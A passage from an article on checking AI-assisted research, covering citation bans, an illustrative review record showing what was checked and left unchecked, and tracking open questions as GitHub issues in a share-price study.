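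The ban also covers only the most obvious failures. Tay tested 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were invented. But a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support could easily escape the ban, and the authors would still be responsible for the error.

### What a reviewer should write down

"Reviewed by M. Ortiz" could mean that Ortiz reran the analysis or skimmed the summary. A useful record shows what someone checked, how, who did it, and what nobody checked. Here is an invented one for the report on `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`:

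| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Material | Report version 3, with 132 claims; repository at commit 3f2a91c |
| Checked in full | The 12 claims that the recommendation rests on |
| Sampled | 40 of the other 120, in two random draws of 20; list attached |
| Method | Opened every cited line; ran the agent's search on an older version with 47 known reads, and it found all 47; did not rerun the speed test |
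| Reviewers | M. Ortiz, who did not write the brief, 3 hours on December 2; a program compared the quoted lines with the repository |
| Errors | One wrong date in the first draw, now corrected; none in the second |
| Left unchecked | 80 claims, including the speed comparison; scripts stored outside the repository |
| Decision | Ortiz approves deletion after four weeks of logging; the speed claim stays out of the release notes |

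The record should show which checks a person did and which a program did. If a model compared the report with the transcript, the record should include the model's name and whether a person looked at the claims it passed. Saving the list of sampled claims lets another reviewer repeat the check or sample different claims. It also allows a rough estimate of how many errors remain. For example, one error in 40 sampled claims suggests about two more among the 80 that nobody checked.

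Each unchecked item also needs an owner if the team intends to return to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham uses GitHub issues, which are notes with a discussion thread attached to the repository. In the share-price study, he opened one asking whether the calculated first-day returns matched published figures. A new Claude session could not answer because the original analysis had used monthly data, which cannot isolate the first day of trading. He then opened a second issue asking for a version based on daily data, which confirmed the earlier results. Later readers can see from the two linked issues why he switched to daily data.
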